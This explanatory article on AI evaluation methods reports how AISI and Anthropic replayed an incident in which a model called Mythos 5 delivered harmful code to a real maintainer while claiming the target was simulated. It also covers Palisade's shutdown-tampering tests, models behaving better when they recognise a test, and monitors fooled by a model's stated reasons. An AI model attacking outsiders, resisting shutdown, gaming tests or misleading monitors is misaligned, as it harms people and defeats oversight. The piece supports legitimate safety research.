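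Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but such a file is just as likely if the maintainer is a human who uses an assistant. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial, although that was the real date. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model, including less capable ones.

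The researchers also stress that every bad argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that usually reaches that conclusion will mostly give arguments for it, good and bad. The maintainer was also a real person, so sound arguments were available for the other side. The drift during the task is harder to explain in these ways.

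Another possibility is that Mythos 5 correctly suspected it was in a replay, where its actions reached nobody. In a wider set of simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 sometimes wrote that its surroundings were fake, but in fewer than 10% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 89% of runs. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays. They doubt that such suspicions explain the findings on Mythos 5.

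The replay's starting point also limits the conclusion, because the model had already chosen its target and prepared the attack. In its own summary, the model had presented the attack as the next step. The experiment therefore tested whether the model would abandon an attack it had prepared, which may be harder than not starting one. Adding the same facts at the beginning of the exercise might have had a larger effect.

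Even with these doubts, the replay gave evidence about the cause of the attacks that reading the model's reasoning could not. The reasoning included the excuse that the target was simulated, which a reader might have accepted as the cause. If it had been the cause, clear evidence that the target was real should have reduced the attacks. A monitoring program that relies on a model's stated reasons can make the same mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident in which Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed the misbehaviour because the model's reasoning justified it.

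### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic published its assessment on the same day as AISI and described the conduct as a severe form of dishonesty. The two analyses are separate but not fully independent, because the teams shared transcripts and discussed their findings, and Anthropic was judging its own product. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested.

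In AISI's wider exercises, which covered 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0% of runs. But the later models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

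Incidents in which the testers misinformed the model should be interpreted differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to outside systems without permission. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. If a model believed what it was told, it had a much better excuse than Mythos 5 had in the replay with 16 corrections. The AISI researchers nevertheless report that Anthropic found a similar bias in how Mythos 5 reasoned about its targets.

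### When clearer instructions change the behaviour

In a well-known test in 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models tampered with the shutdown mechanism and carried on. This looked like self-preservation, as if the models wanted to keep running, but it turned out to have a different explanation.

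Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, noticed that the models had two conflicting instructions, to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they reworded the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning also suggested that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task.

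This counterfactual explanation identifies the lack of a clear priority in the instructions as the feature that mattered. If the instructions had set one, the models would have complied. Models with a strong drive to keep running would have had a reason to resist under either wording. A weak drive that yields to a clear order would still fit the result, so the experiment rules out self-preservation as an overriding goal but not as a contributing factor. The finding also doesn't cover every model and prompt. Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several models sometimes interfered even when explicitly instructed not to.

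The contrast with Mythos 5 is smaller than it first appears, because an explicit instruction had a large effect in both cases. In the AISI replay, a set of facts failed to stop the model, although it should have worked out from them that it had to stop. If Järviniemi and colleagues had tested only the ban, they might have blamed the whole incident on unclear instructions, and if they had tested only the facts, they might have thought that nothing would stop the model. Unclear instructions explain the three replays that continued despite the ban least well, although the model may give less weight to an order in a summary than to one from the user.

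### How many runs does "no change" need?

A language model can act differently each time it starts from the same text, so an unchanged result in one or two runs is very weak evidence that the change had no effect. The number of runs needed depends on how often the model misbehaves.

The easiest case is one like Mythos 5, where every run misbehaves. If the true rate is r, the chance that all n runs misbehave is rⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a lower limit for r:

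r = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 25, the limit is 0.89. So after 25 attacks in 25 replays, the true rate with all 16 corrections was probably at least 89%, and the corrections probably lowered it by at most about 11 percentage points. This is convincing evidence of little or no change. The result with the ban is less precise, since three attacks in 25 are consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 31%, but that whole range is far below 89%.

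If the misbehaviour occurs in only some runs, the tester has to compare two uncertain rates. When a share p misbehaves both with and without the added fact, the 95% margin of error on the difference is approximately

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of runs of each version. The margin is widest when p is one half.

| Runs of each version | Lowest plausible rate if every run misbehaves | Margin of error on the difference if half misbehave in both versions |
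|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 44 points |
| 25 | 89% | 28 points |
| 50 | 94% | 20 points |
| 100 | 97% | 14 points |
| 200 | 99% | 10 points |

With 25 runs of each version, the tester might see no difference even if the added fact had cut the rate from 50% to about 25%. Ruling out a change of more than about 10 percentage points takes around 200 runs of each. Changes in rare misbehaviour are even harder to detect. Opus 4.8 tried to deliver harmful code in 8% of AISI's wider exercises, and a tester would need about 550 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting that an added fact had halved this rate.

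Detecting a large effect takes far fewer runs than showing that there is no effect, which favours counterfactuals. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompts. In an example from *Sample binary causal claims*, a page on Karvonen's website, a model answering a programming question converted the name of a data field into a different style in 22 of 30 runs. When the field had a meaningless name, the converted name appeared in none of 30. Thirty runs of each version are plenty to detect a difference of 73 percentage points. But if the converted name had appeared in 22 of 30 runs of both versions, the margin of error on the difference would have been 22 points, too wide to conclude safely that the name makes no difference.

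It may be hard to find an easier substitute for running the edited prompt. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents tools for reading a model's internal activations and asked them to predict the results of such edits. These agents predicted no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

Repeating a scenario reduces the effect of chance but doesn't make the scenario more representative. All of AISI's replays began from one incident, so even a thousand of them would mainly show how Mythos 5 behaves in that situation. The wider exercises used 100 scenarios, usually with several runs of each. Runs of the same scenario tend to resemble one another, so 500 of these runs provide less information than single runs of 500 different scenarios would.

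A tester should also include an edit that ought to change the behaviour, to check that the replay can detect a change. If the model attacks regardless of what its notes contain, perhaps because it pays little attention to them, finding that a particular fact has no effect is uninformative. In AISI's experiment, the ban served this purpose.
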